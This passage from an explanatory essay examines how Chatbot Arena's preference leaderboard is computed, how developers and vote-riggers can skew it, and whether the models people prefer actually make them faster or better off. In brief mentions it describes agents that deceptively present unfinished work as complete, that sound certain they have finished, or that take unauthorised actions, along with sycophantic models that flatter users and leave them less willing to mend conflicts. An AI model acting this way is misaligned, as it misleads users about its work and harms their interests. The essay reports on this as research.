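That kind of compromise is harmless if the misfit is small, but the misfit can be large because the formula makes strong assumptions. It assumes that one number describes how good a model is, that this number is the same for every voter and every kind of prompt, and that each vote is a separate piece of evidence.

In Chiang and colleagues' own data, a model's strength can depend heavily on the prompt. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4-Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53% of those on film recommendations. On Arena's scale, those are leads of nearly 600 points and about 20 points. Thirty prompts are too few for precise figures, but the difference is far too large to be noise. The third assumption also fails to some degree, because many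 people vote more than once and each person's votes reflect their habits.

When groups of voters want different things, there may be no correct ranking. Suppose 300 people compare three models, and each person votes on all three pairs.

| Group | Voters | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 120 | A | B | C |
| Novelists | 90 | B | C | A |
| Students | 90 | C | A | B |

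The programmers and the students prefer A to B, so A beats B 210–90. The programmers and the novelists prefer B to C, so B beats C 210–90. But the novelists and the students prefer C to A, so C beats A 180–120. Everyone ranks the three consistently, but a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The Bradley–Terry model still produces a ranking. A has 330 wins, B has 300 and C has 270, so A comes first and C comes last, about 47 points behind. The scores predict that A would win 57% of votes against C, but it won 40%. If 30 more novelists replaced 30 of the programmers, B would come first, even though the models and each person's preferences were unchanged.

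*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that doesn't assume a single ranking. A maximal lottery assigns each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities wins at least half its votes, on average, against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets a probability of 100%. In the example, A gets 40%, B gets 20%, and C, which the Bradley–Terry model ranked last, also gets 40%.

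Circles of this kind may be rare at the top of real leaderboards. When Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to Arena votes, it gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which means no other model in the set beat it in the combined votes. But Gemini's results were much weaker for some languages than for others. The researchers then looked for the lottery with the best result in its worst language group, and that lottery spread the probability over four models from four companies. The main problem with a single winner on Arena seems to be that it serves some groups poorly, even though it wins overall.

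### Do groups of people prefer different models?

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each person opened conversations on topics of their choice, some deliberately personal or controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers prompted the models to keep their answers to 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

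The ranking varied with both the people and the topic. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher in Africa. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not in ordinary conversation, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Some of these shifts are probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 participants, the results for the top ten models varied a lot between groups, so a regional ranking based on a small group is uncertain.

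The result about the winner is less fragile. In the US sample, the model most likely to be chosen when it was one of the four on offer had a 45% chance. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people would still have picked another model.

They also simulated letting one group choose a model for everyone. When 100 white Americans chose, the US sample as a whole was slightly better off than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off.

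The HUMAINE study, reported in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), has many more raters and newer models. Its 23,404 participants in the US and the UK compared 28 models. They talked to two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, then chose between them overall and on four separate qualities. The analysis estimates a general strength for each model, with adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics, and then weights the groups to match the census.

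Age made the most difference. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Ranks exaggerate the differences somewhat, because many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a small change in votes could move them several places. Despite the disagreement between groups, there was a clear overall winner, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a 95.6% probability of ranking first. The researchers work for Prolific, the company that recruited the participants, which benefits if people decide that AI evaluation needs representative samples. The data are public, so others can check the result.

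Participants declared a tie in 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when comparing the models on "Trust, Ethics & Safety". The models may have been equally safe, or the conversations, nearly three quarters of which were requests for information, may never have raised anything that would show a difference. Either way, ordinary chats are a poor way to collect votes about safety.

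Raters can also differ in ways that don't affect the ranking. Chen and colleagues compared people's first recorded votes on Arena. For the same pair of unchanged models, the chance that a new voter rejected both answers rose by 1.25 percentage points a month. A leaderboard that averaged scores out of ten would probably have penalised models tested later. Head-to-head votes largely avoid this, because a harsh voter is harsh about both answers. When raters score answers one at a time, the analyst has to estimate each rater's severity.

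### How few votes can change the order

Zhao and colleagues tested how careless voting affects a ranking. They took about 55,000 public Arena votes on 64 models, treated them as correct, and replaced some with random votes. With 10% replaced, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b stayed at 21st. The 10% is an assumption, because nobody knows what share of Arena's voters vote carelessly.

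Random votes shouldn't favour any particular model. If A beats B 64% of the time and a tenth of the votes become coin tosses, A's share falls to 62.6% and its lead shrinks from 100 points to about 90, but A still ranks higher. The five-place moves therefore probably happened because the models in the middle of the table were so close together. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%, which looks like chance. The difference between 34th and 39th place means little, with or without careless voters.

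Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change the leader. Trying every combination is impossible, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and fit the scores again to confirm that the order changed. A smaller set of votes might also change it.

| Votes | Removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|
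| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, language model as judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human raters | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, two votes decided which of two versions of GPT-4 ranked first. In both, a GPT-4 version lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect because the formula adjusts a model's score by the difference between the actual result and the predicted result. A model with a 95% chance of winning loses almost twice as many points from a defeat as a model with an even chance. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior researcher, suggested in The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* that the voters may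 have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

Two votes in 57,477 can reverse the order of two models only if their scores were almost identical, so it is sensible to treat the two versions of GPT-4 as tied. Removing votes at random had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In every other dataset, it stayed the same in all 100.

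They suggest that MT-bench's ranking is sturdier because the benchmark uses expert raters and carefully written questions. Expert raters can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was still much sturdier than Arena's when a language model did the judging. MT-bench also compared only six models, which differed widely in ability. The gap between first and second place probably matters more than who cast the votes.

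### What a confidence interval leaves out

Arena publishes a confidence interval with each score. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and fits the scores again. It does this many times, and the interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of a model's scores. This shows how much the score would typically vary if similar people cast another batch of similar votes.

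Small leads take many votes to establish. If two models were compared only with each other, it would take about 50 decided votes to distinguish a 100-point lead from a tie, about 1,200 for a 20-point lead, and more than 18,000 for a 5-point lead.

Arena also uses the intervals to assign ranks. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. This protects models from an unfairly low rank, but it places some higher than they deserve. The ranking is steadier as a result, though Huang and colleagues could still change the group of models in first place by removing 29 influential votes.

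A score's confidence interval doesn't cover errors that more votes would repeat. If voters miss mistakes that are stated confidently, or if most voters are young programmers, the next batch of votes will have the same fault. More votes then narrow the interval around the same misleading score.

Arena's designers, Chiang and colleagues, partly address this by calculating their intervals with a method that remains valid even when the Bradley–Terry assumptions are false. But when those assumptions are false, the interval covers the score that best fits the votes, which may not describe any real contest. In the example of the programmers, novelists and students, a million votes would give A a very precise 47-point lead over C even though most voters would prefer C.

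Their other evidence concerns the prompts and the votes. An automatic sorting of visitors' prompts found 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1% of the total. The crowd's overall verdicts favored the same models as the experts'. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, but it weights the votes so that every pairing counts equally. These are good reasons to trust the ranking when the gaps are large and the reader's needs resemble those of the average visitor. Chiang and colleagues expected visitors to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. Because Arena's voters are anonymous, it can't correct for an unbalanced sample by weighting votes by age, ethnicity and politics, as Petrova and colleagues could.

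## What happens to a preference ranking when developers compete on it?

Careless or unrepresentative voters would distort a ranking even without competition between developers. Developers who want to rank well add a second problem, because they choose which models to submit and what to train them on. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

The most detailed study of this problem on Arena is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Shivalika Singh and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. They combined records of about two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. The study began after Cohere researchers noticed that one of the company's models appeared on Arena less often than proprietary rivals. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the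 site, disputed most of the findings. Cohere and LMArena both have a commercial interest in the answer.

### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and sends them the results privately. To find out which developers did this, Singh and colleagues used a program to open 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and ask the models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs.

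Models don't always identify their makers correctly. LMArena's own experimental routers, which pass each prompt to another company's model, mostly identified themselves as ChatGPT, and two of Meta's 27 variants were identified from a single reply each. But LMArena didn't contest the count in its response. The site acknowledges helping Meta test models before the release of Llama 4 in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report on the study.

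The two sides also disagree about whether this was a hidden privilege. LMArena points out that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and says any developer can submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. It counts nine pre-release tests for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. But in the same response, LMArena promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. The existing policy therefore made private testing public knowledge but did not clearly say that developers could test many variants at once. Cohere's researchers say they learned of the practice only after they contacted the site in November 2024.

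### How picking the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants whose true score is 1,200. Each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, roughly what 1,200 votes would give. A single variant scores 1,200 on average, but the highest of the ten scores averages about 1,215. The highest score falls below 1,200 only if all ten errors are negative, which happens about one time in a thousand.

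The excess grows with the number of variants, though more and more slowly.

| Equally good variants tested | Average excess in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 22 |

With 3,000 votes per variant, the random error falls to about 6.3 points. For 50 equally good variants, Singh and colleagues then calculate an excess of 17.7 points, but their approximate formula gives too high a result for so few variants. The exact figure is about 14, and LMArena's own simulation gave about 11, so the two sides are fairly close on how much luck alone can add.

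In March 2025, Singh and colleagues also submitted the same Cohere model to the live site twice, under different labels. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlap. That is correct, but a developer can still benefit from the noise by publishing the higher score.

Fresh votes after release remove the excess if Arena discards the earlier votes. If it pools them, the excess shrinks gradually. In the ten-variant example, another 1,200 votes would cut the excess from 15 points to about 8, and cutting it to 1.5 would take nearly 11,000 new votes. LMArena is right that this part of the effect eventually disappears, but the score is most inflated just after launch, when the new model gets the most attention.

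### When the variants really differ

Developers usually test models that were trained differently, not 27 identical ones, so some will really be more popular than others. Singh and colleagues also simulated this case, but their paper reports the results inconsistently. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, argues that this gain depends almost entirely on how different the variants are assumed to be, and that the simulation mixes luck with real differences. It adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

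Suppose the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes, which leaves 6.3 points of random error in its score. The winner's measured score will be about 47 points above the average variant's. About 43 of those points are real, and only four are luck that will disappear when the winner is scored again with new votes.

Whether the other 43 points are a problem depends on what the ranking claims to show. Arena's visitors prefer the winning variant, so its score is a fair record of their preference. But suppose half the variation between the variants comes from how helpful they are and half from how long or confident their answers are. Then about 21 of the 43 points come from length or confidence, and collecting more votes won't remove them. A rival that submits one model gets no such advantage. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations,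 a developer with a weaker set of models overtook a stronger one by submitting several variants.

The Decoder reports that the operators think it is good if testing helps developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. This defence of testing is reasonable, but it depends on the disputed assumption that satisfying those preferences makes a model better.

Nobody outside Arena knows how much real variants differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. This suggests variants can differ by tens of points, but it is only one pair of models, and the confidence intervals are wide. The scores of Meta's 27 variants would be much better evidence, but LMArena publishes results only for publicly available models. In *Understanding the recent criticism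 of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) asks for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants tested and all their scores. This would let readers distinguish one lucky or well-adapted variant from a family of models that all do well.

### Who gets the votes and prompts

Each battle also gives the developer a real user's prompt to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate from the number of battles that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. They estimate that another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models.

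Part of the difference comes from how often the site shows each model. On the busiest days in the sample, one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in 34% of battles, while Reka, a smaller company, never exceeded 3.3%. These rates are rough because they come from only 100 to 150 battles a day. Developers also get more data by testing private variants. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. A developer that hosts its own model sees every prompt sent to it, whereas one whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data.

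LMArena objected that a figure of 8.8% for open models excluded open-weight models such as Llama, and said the correct share was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree when they count the same models. LMArena also confirmed that it shows the best models more often, to improve visitors' experience. The evidence establishes that access was unequal. However, appearing more often makes a model's Bradley–Terry score more precise without raising it by itself, and it helps the developer only if the data are useful for training.

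### Does training on Arena data help?

To test this, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena conversations in the training data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also gave the copies MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

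| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, giving the study its headline gain of 112%. LMArena correctly replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on Arena itself. ArenaHard rankings track Arena rankings closely (Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6%), but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena conversations.

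The experiment doesn't quite support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that such training fits models to Arena without improving them in general. MMLU tests knowledge, and a model could become a much better conversational assistant without learning new facts. A better test would have people who don't use Arena bring their own questions and compare the three copies' answers. If the gain vanished on those questions, it would be specific to Arena.

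Many live prompts recur, which makes it easier to prepare for the test than if every prompt were new. Among 197,217 single-turn prompts that Arena sent to Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Since July 2025, Arena has limited how many votes it counts on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. This makes memorised answers less useful, although a developer can still learn what kinds of question visitors ask and what style they like.

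### Models that stop competing

Of the 243 public models that Singh and colleagues tracked, 205 had almost stopped appearing by March and April 2025, but the site officially listed only 47 as retired. The share that had almost disappeared was 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source ones. The difference between these groups is real but modest, and any site with limited votes has to retire old models. The evidence better supports the complaint that most of the removals were unannounced. LMArena promised to mark retired models, and Arena now keeps a public list.

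Removing models can also distort the scores, because the mix of prompts changes over time. Russian prompts grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, and found that removing one model before the second kind became common changed the order of the models. They chose large differences between the tasks, so the simulation shows that the distortion is possible but not how large it is on Arena.

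Arena weights votes to correct for how often each model appears, but weighting can't show how a retired model would have done on prompts it never received. Comparisons between current models and long-retired ones are therefore less reliable than comparisons between models that are still competing.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. Users were puzzled because the released model seemed worse than models ranked below it. Arena had ranked a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model optimised for human preference. Arena released more than 2,000 battles for public review, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policy.

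The votes for the experimental version may have been sincere, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about another model. The episode also suggests that a developer can tune a model to Arena's voters in ways that other users don't value, although user complaints are weaker evidence than a blind comparison of the two versions would be.

### Deliberate vote manipulation

Someone could also try to influence the ranking by casting dishonest votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) used an offline copy of Arena and estimated that, without protections such as bot detection, an attacker would need roughly a thousand votes to change the ranking. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones and found that hundreds could be enough to improve a model's rank, which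 is unsurprising because so few votes separate some neighbouring models. Neither simulation shows that anyone has rigged the live ranking.

Arena's developers worked on defences with the first study's research team. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and more bot tests. These measures make an attack more expensive. In September 2025 Arena also began removing votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. The second study found that the defences it tested needed improvement.

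### What the rules allow in 2026

The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants privately and withdraw them. It sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish the scores of rejected ones. Singh and colleagues had asked for such a limit, suggesting a maximum of three variants at a time, and for those scores to be published. Up to 80% of battles may include an unreleased model, and Arena shares the resulting conversations with the developer.

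Arena has made other rules stricter. A developer that wants a score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This addresses the Maverick problem and improves validity, because the score must now describe the model that people can use.

Arena also marks the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes" after release. In 2025 LMArena promised 2,000 fresh votes, but only for models tested alongside more than ten others. The new rule covers every privately tested model but doesn't specify a number. It also doesn't require Arena to drop the earlier votes, so some of the luck from selection may remain in the score. Arena can drop earlier votes, as it did in July 2026 when it recalculated one Claude model's scores on four leaderboards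 using only votes from that month onwards.

Under the April edition of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers could also choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The later edition omits the sentence allowing this. If developers can still choose one, they could adapt a model's style to Arena's voters without changing the model.

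LMArena published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, so outsiders can check the calculations. They can't fully check the selection of models, because LMArena releases only a fraction of its data. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that the released data left out private battles, so they had to collect their own data.

### Selling evaluations and predicting votes

Arena now sells evaluations, and Sacra, an investment research firm, describes Arena's early customers as mainly AI labs and large companies. They pay based on usage, including the number of battles and votes. If this covers private tests, Arena earns more when developers test more variants, so strictly limiting those tests would reduce its revenue. According to Sacra's *Arena owns model feedback loop*, the same votes also help train Max, Arena's router, which chooses the model to handle each request. None of this is evidence that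 Arena has changed a score to please a customer, but it is a good reason to want outside audits.

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a model's score before enough people have voted. Arena trains a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score, on millions of past votes. The model being tested answers real prompts from the site, and the reward model compares its answers with those of other models to predict how people would vote. Arena's usual formula then turns the predicted votes into a score. This takes less than an hour.

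To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes up to the end of April 2026 and predicted the scores of models released later. The predicted and actual rankings correlated at more than 0.98, but this is less impressive because models that are far apart are easy to order. The results for pairs of models are more informative. AutoEval picked the better model more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

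This is good evidence that AutoEval predicts votes, but a program that predicts votes will also reproduce the voters' mistakes. Arena suggests using it to pick the most promising models from a large pool before testing them with people. A developer could then screen hundreds of variants in the time it now takes to test a few, but would also have an incentive to find answers that the reward model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues used an automated preference model in much the same way to make false paragraphs more persuasive. AutoEval was accurate on models that, as far as anyone knows, developers had not selected with it, so Arena will need to repeat the test once they have.

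Arena's factuality leaderboard, launched the same month, is more promising for validity. It ranks models on the accuracy of their answers as well as on preference, so a confident mistake should lower a model's rank even if the voter missed it. How much this helps depends on how well Arena can check the facts.

### Ranking agents by what happens in use

In June 2026 Arena launched a ranking of agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The ranking uses signals from each session, including whether the user downloads a file, expresses disapproval or has to repeat a request. Arena randomly varies the agent's components, such as the main model, and estimates how much each one changes these signals. Random assignment is a strength because it balances the tasks across models. Without it, a simple average could overrate models that received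 easier tasks.

Two corrections Arena made in autumn 2026 show how a signal can measure the wrong thing. Arena had defined "steerability" as whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and a model that made none earned no credit. Arena now judges every turn it can, so getting a task right the first time counts. A similar signal had measured how quickly an agent recovered from command-line errors, and it also gave no credit for avoiding them. The old rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. Arena replaced that signal with the number of failures per command, as judged by a language model.

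Both changes improve validity, because the old scores could reward a worse agent. But a model's August and November scores now measure different things. Arena says it will recalculate past scores under both new definitions. It should, because otherwise a developer's apparent progress could come entirely from the new definitions.

Behavioural signals are more directly related to useful work than a vote between two answers. Someone who downloads a report probably wanted it, but the download doesn't show that the report was correct, and a user who misses a mistake won't express disapproval. Developers can also optimise for these signals, for example by training an agent to produce more files or to sound certain that it has finished. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which checks for unauthorised actions, false attribution and agents that deceptively present work as complete. The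 index could catch some failures that users miss if its detection method is harder to fool than users are.

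## Do the systems people prefer serve them better?

Votes, downloads and complaints all depend on what users notice. To find out whether the systems people prefer also serve them better, researchers have to measure the results separately, which would provide criterion evidence for preference ratings. Programming is convenient for this because researchers can use hidden tests to check whether a program works and can time how long it took to write.

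### Do programmers prefer the model that speeds them up?

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both preference and performance. In the study, 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI. The rest had one of seven models, which either completed code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window. The researchers recorded how often people accepted a suggestion or copied code from a chat answer, and asked them at the end to rate the model's helpfulness out of ten.

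People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. The table shows how three families of models changed that time and how people responded to them. CodeLlama-34b is a larger version of CodeLlama-7b.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Chat answers copied | Helpfulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 29% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds | 5% | 27% | 3.3 |
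| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds | 15% | 35% | 5.1 |

People finished tasks more than a minute faster with the larger CodeLlama than with the smaller one, yet the larger one was the least popular of the three models on every measure. The times are uncertain because each version of a model had only about 25 to 35 users. But among people using chat, those with the larger CodeLlama were 22.8% faster, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8% to 38.7%.

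Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance, but three families of models are too few to establish that. GPT-3.5 did better than CodeLlama-7b on every measure, so that pair ranks the same on preference and speed, and most of the mismatch comes from a single model. The study does support the claim that a model can be useful but unpopular.

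Participants' comments suggest why this model was unpopular. In chat, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models, and people complained about the wait even though the delay had no significant effect on their performance. In autocomplete, 54% of the comments said the model lacked context, for example because it suggested code in the wrong programming language. People also rated chat as more helpful than autocomplete, although they performed about equally well with either.

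One behavioural measure did match the speeds: whether an accepted suggestion was still in the person's code 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it laid out properly and then delete it, so acceptance is weak evidence of its value. After a minute they have had time to read it, so whether they keep it is a better measure.

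Scores on HumanEval, an automatic test of programming ability, also predicted speed better than preferences did, but a much higher score did not always mean much faster work. GPT-3.5 in chat scored 85% higher than the larger CodeLlama, but people using it were only 8.3% faster, and the confidence interval includes no difference. GPT-4o got the highest helpfulness rating, 6.9, but its users were not significantly faster than those who chatted with GPT-3.5.

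### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

Those participants were solving small exercises set by someone else. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, with professionals working on their own projects. Sixteen developers chose 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude models from the period.

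After the study, the developers estimated how much AI had changed their working time. The table applies the averages to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

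The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. But they misjudged the effect of AI, likely because nobody did the same task both with and without it. A developer who finished in two hours with AI had to imagine how long the work would have taken without it.

Screen recordings show that when developers used AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and checking it. Some developers said working this way took less effort. People may well mistake easier work for faster work, but Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence on whether the developers were accepting slower work because it was easier.

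The trial compared AI with no AI, so it is only indirect evidence about votes between two models. It is still a reason for caution about such votes, because these developers had much more evidence to judge by than a visitor to a voting site has. They used the tools for hours on code they knew well, and another developer usually reviewed the result.

The evidence for the slowdown itself is weaker than the evidence for the gap between belief and measurement. The slowdown's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%, and it is hard for AI to help expert contributors on large, mature projects. In an earlier trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers all wrote the same simple web server, and Becker and colleagues report that those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were 56% faster. The choice of tasks in the later trial may also have put AI at a disadvantage.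 One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had held back important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. If others did the same, the trial missed some of the work in which AI helped most.

### What the 2026 follow-up changes

This problem became much worse when METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks from August 2025 onwards. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

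Both intervals include zero, but the researchers think the true benefit is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and the study now paid $50 an hour rather than $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis of the data, estimates a time saving of about 6% overall and about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour high values.

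So the 19% slowdown shouldn't be quoted as a fact about current tools. But the follow-up doesn't make the developers' opinions look any more informative. Developers believed that AI saved them time both in early 2025, when it probably didn't, and in early 2026, when it probably did, so we can't use their belief to determine whether it does.

People may strongly prefer AI because it benefits them, but when the keenest users refuse to join the comparison group, researchers can't measure that benefit. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In METR's pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Anthropic models and gave everyone eight hours to make the same program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 had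 achieved after eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast.

A single task in a pilot can't support a general ranking. But the design suits the claims people make from leaderboards better than a comparison with no AI does, because it measures which of two models gets more done. If blind voters also compared the same two models on similar work, researchers could see directly whether the votes predict the speeds.

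### How large are the gains people report?

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked respondents in three different ways how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

AI can speed up a task much more than it helps the overall project, even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. The speed-up is enormous, but the gain to the project is small because the researcher would never have spent a week on a dashboard. A rating of whether the AI "helped" doesn't distinguish the speed-up from the gain to the project.

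Some answers were too high on either reading. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though they may also have overcorrected. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample was far from random.

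Employees at AI companies give high estimates too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic staff guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which was reviewing the company's internal data, considered these answers very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. Speeding up each employee's work doesn't necessarily speed up the company's progress by the same factor, so the first figure is a poor substitute for the second.

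The error also appears on tasks that take a minute or two. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, asked one group to predict how long simple tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and randomly assigned a second group to do them with or without one. The first group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds. It saved 7.5 seconds, which wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero. On the easiest tasks, such as naming one Olympic medallist, people with AI were ten seconds slower because they had to write a prompt and read the reply.

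Experience within a session made this worse. In another of their experiments, people who had just done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had worked alone. Those who had used AI were also less likely to think the tasks would be faster without it. Repeated use grew here without saving any time, although companies often treat it as a sign that a product is working. The tasks did feel easier with AI. People rated their mental effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 without it.

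### Advice that people like and act on

Personal advice can't be scored by completion time or hidden tests, so researchers have to choose another outcome. In experiments from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model advised people about an interpersonal conflict. Those advised by the sycophantic model rated its answers higher in quality, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to try to repair the conflict.

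The researchers looked for a cause in the models' answers. The sycophantic model was much less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This analysis was exploratory, so it only suggests an explanation, but the explanation is plausible because someone who hears only their own side of an argument has less reason to apologise.

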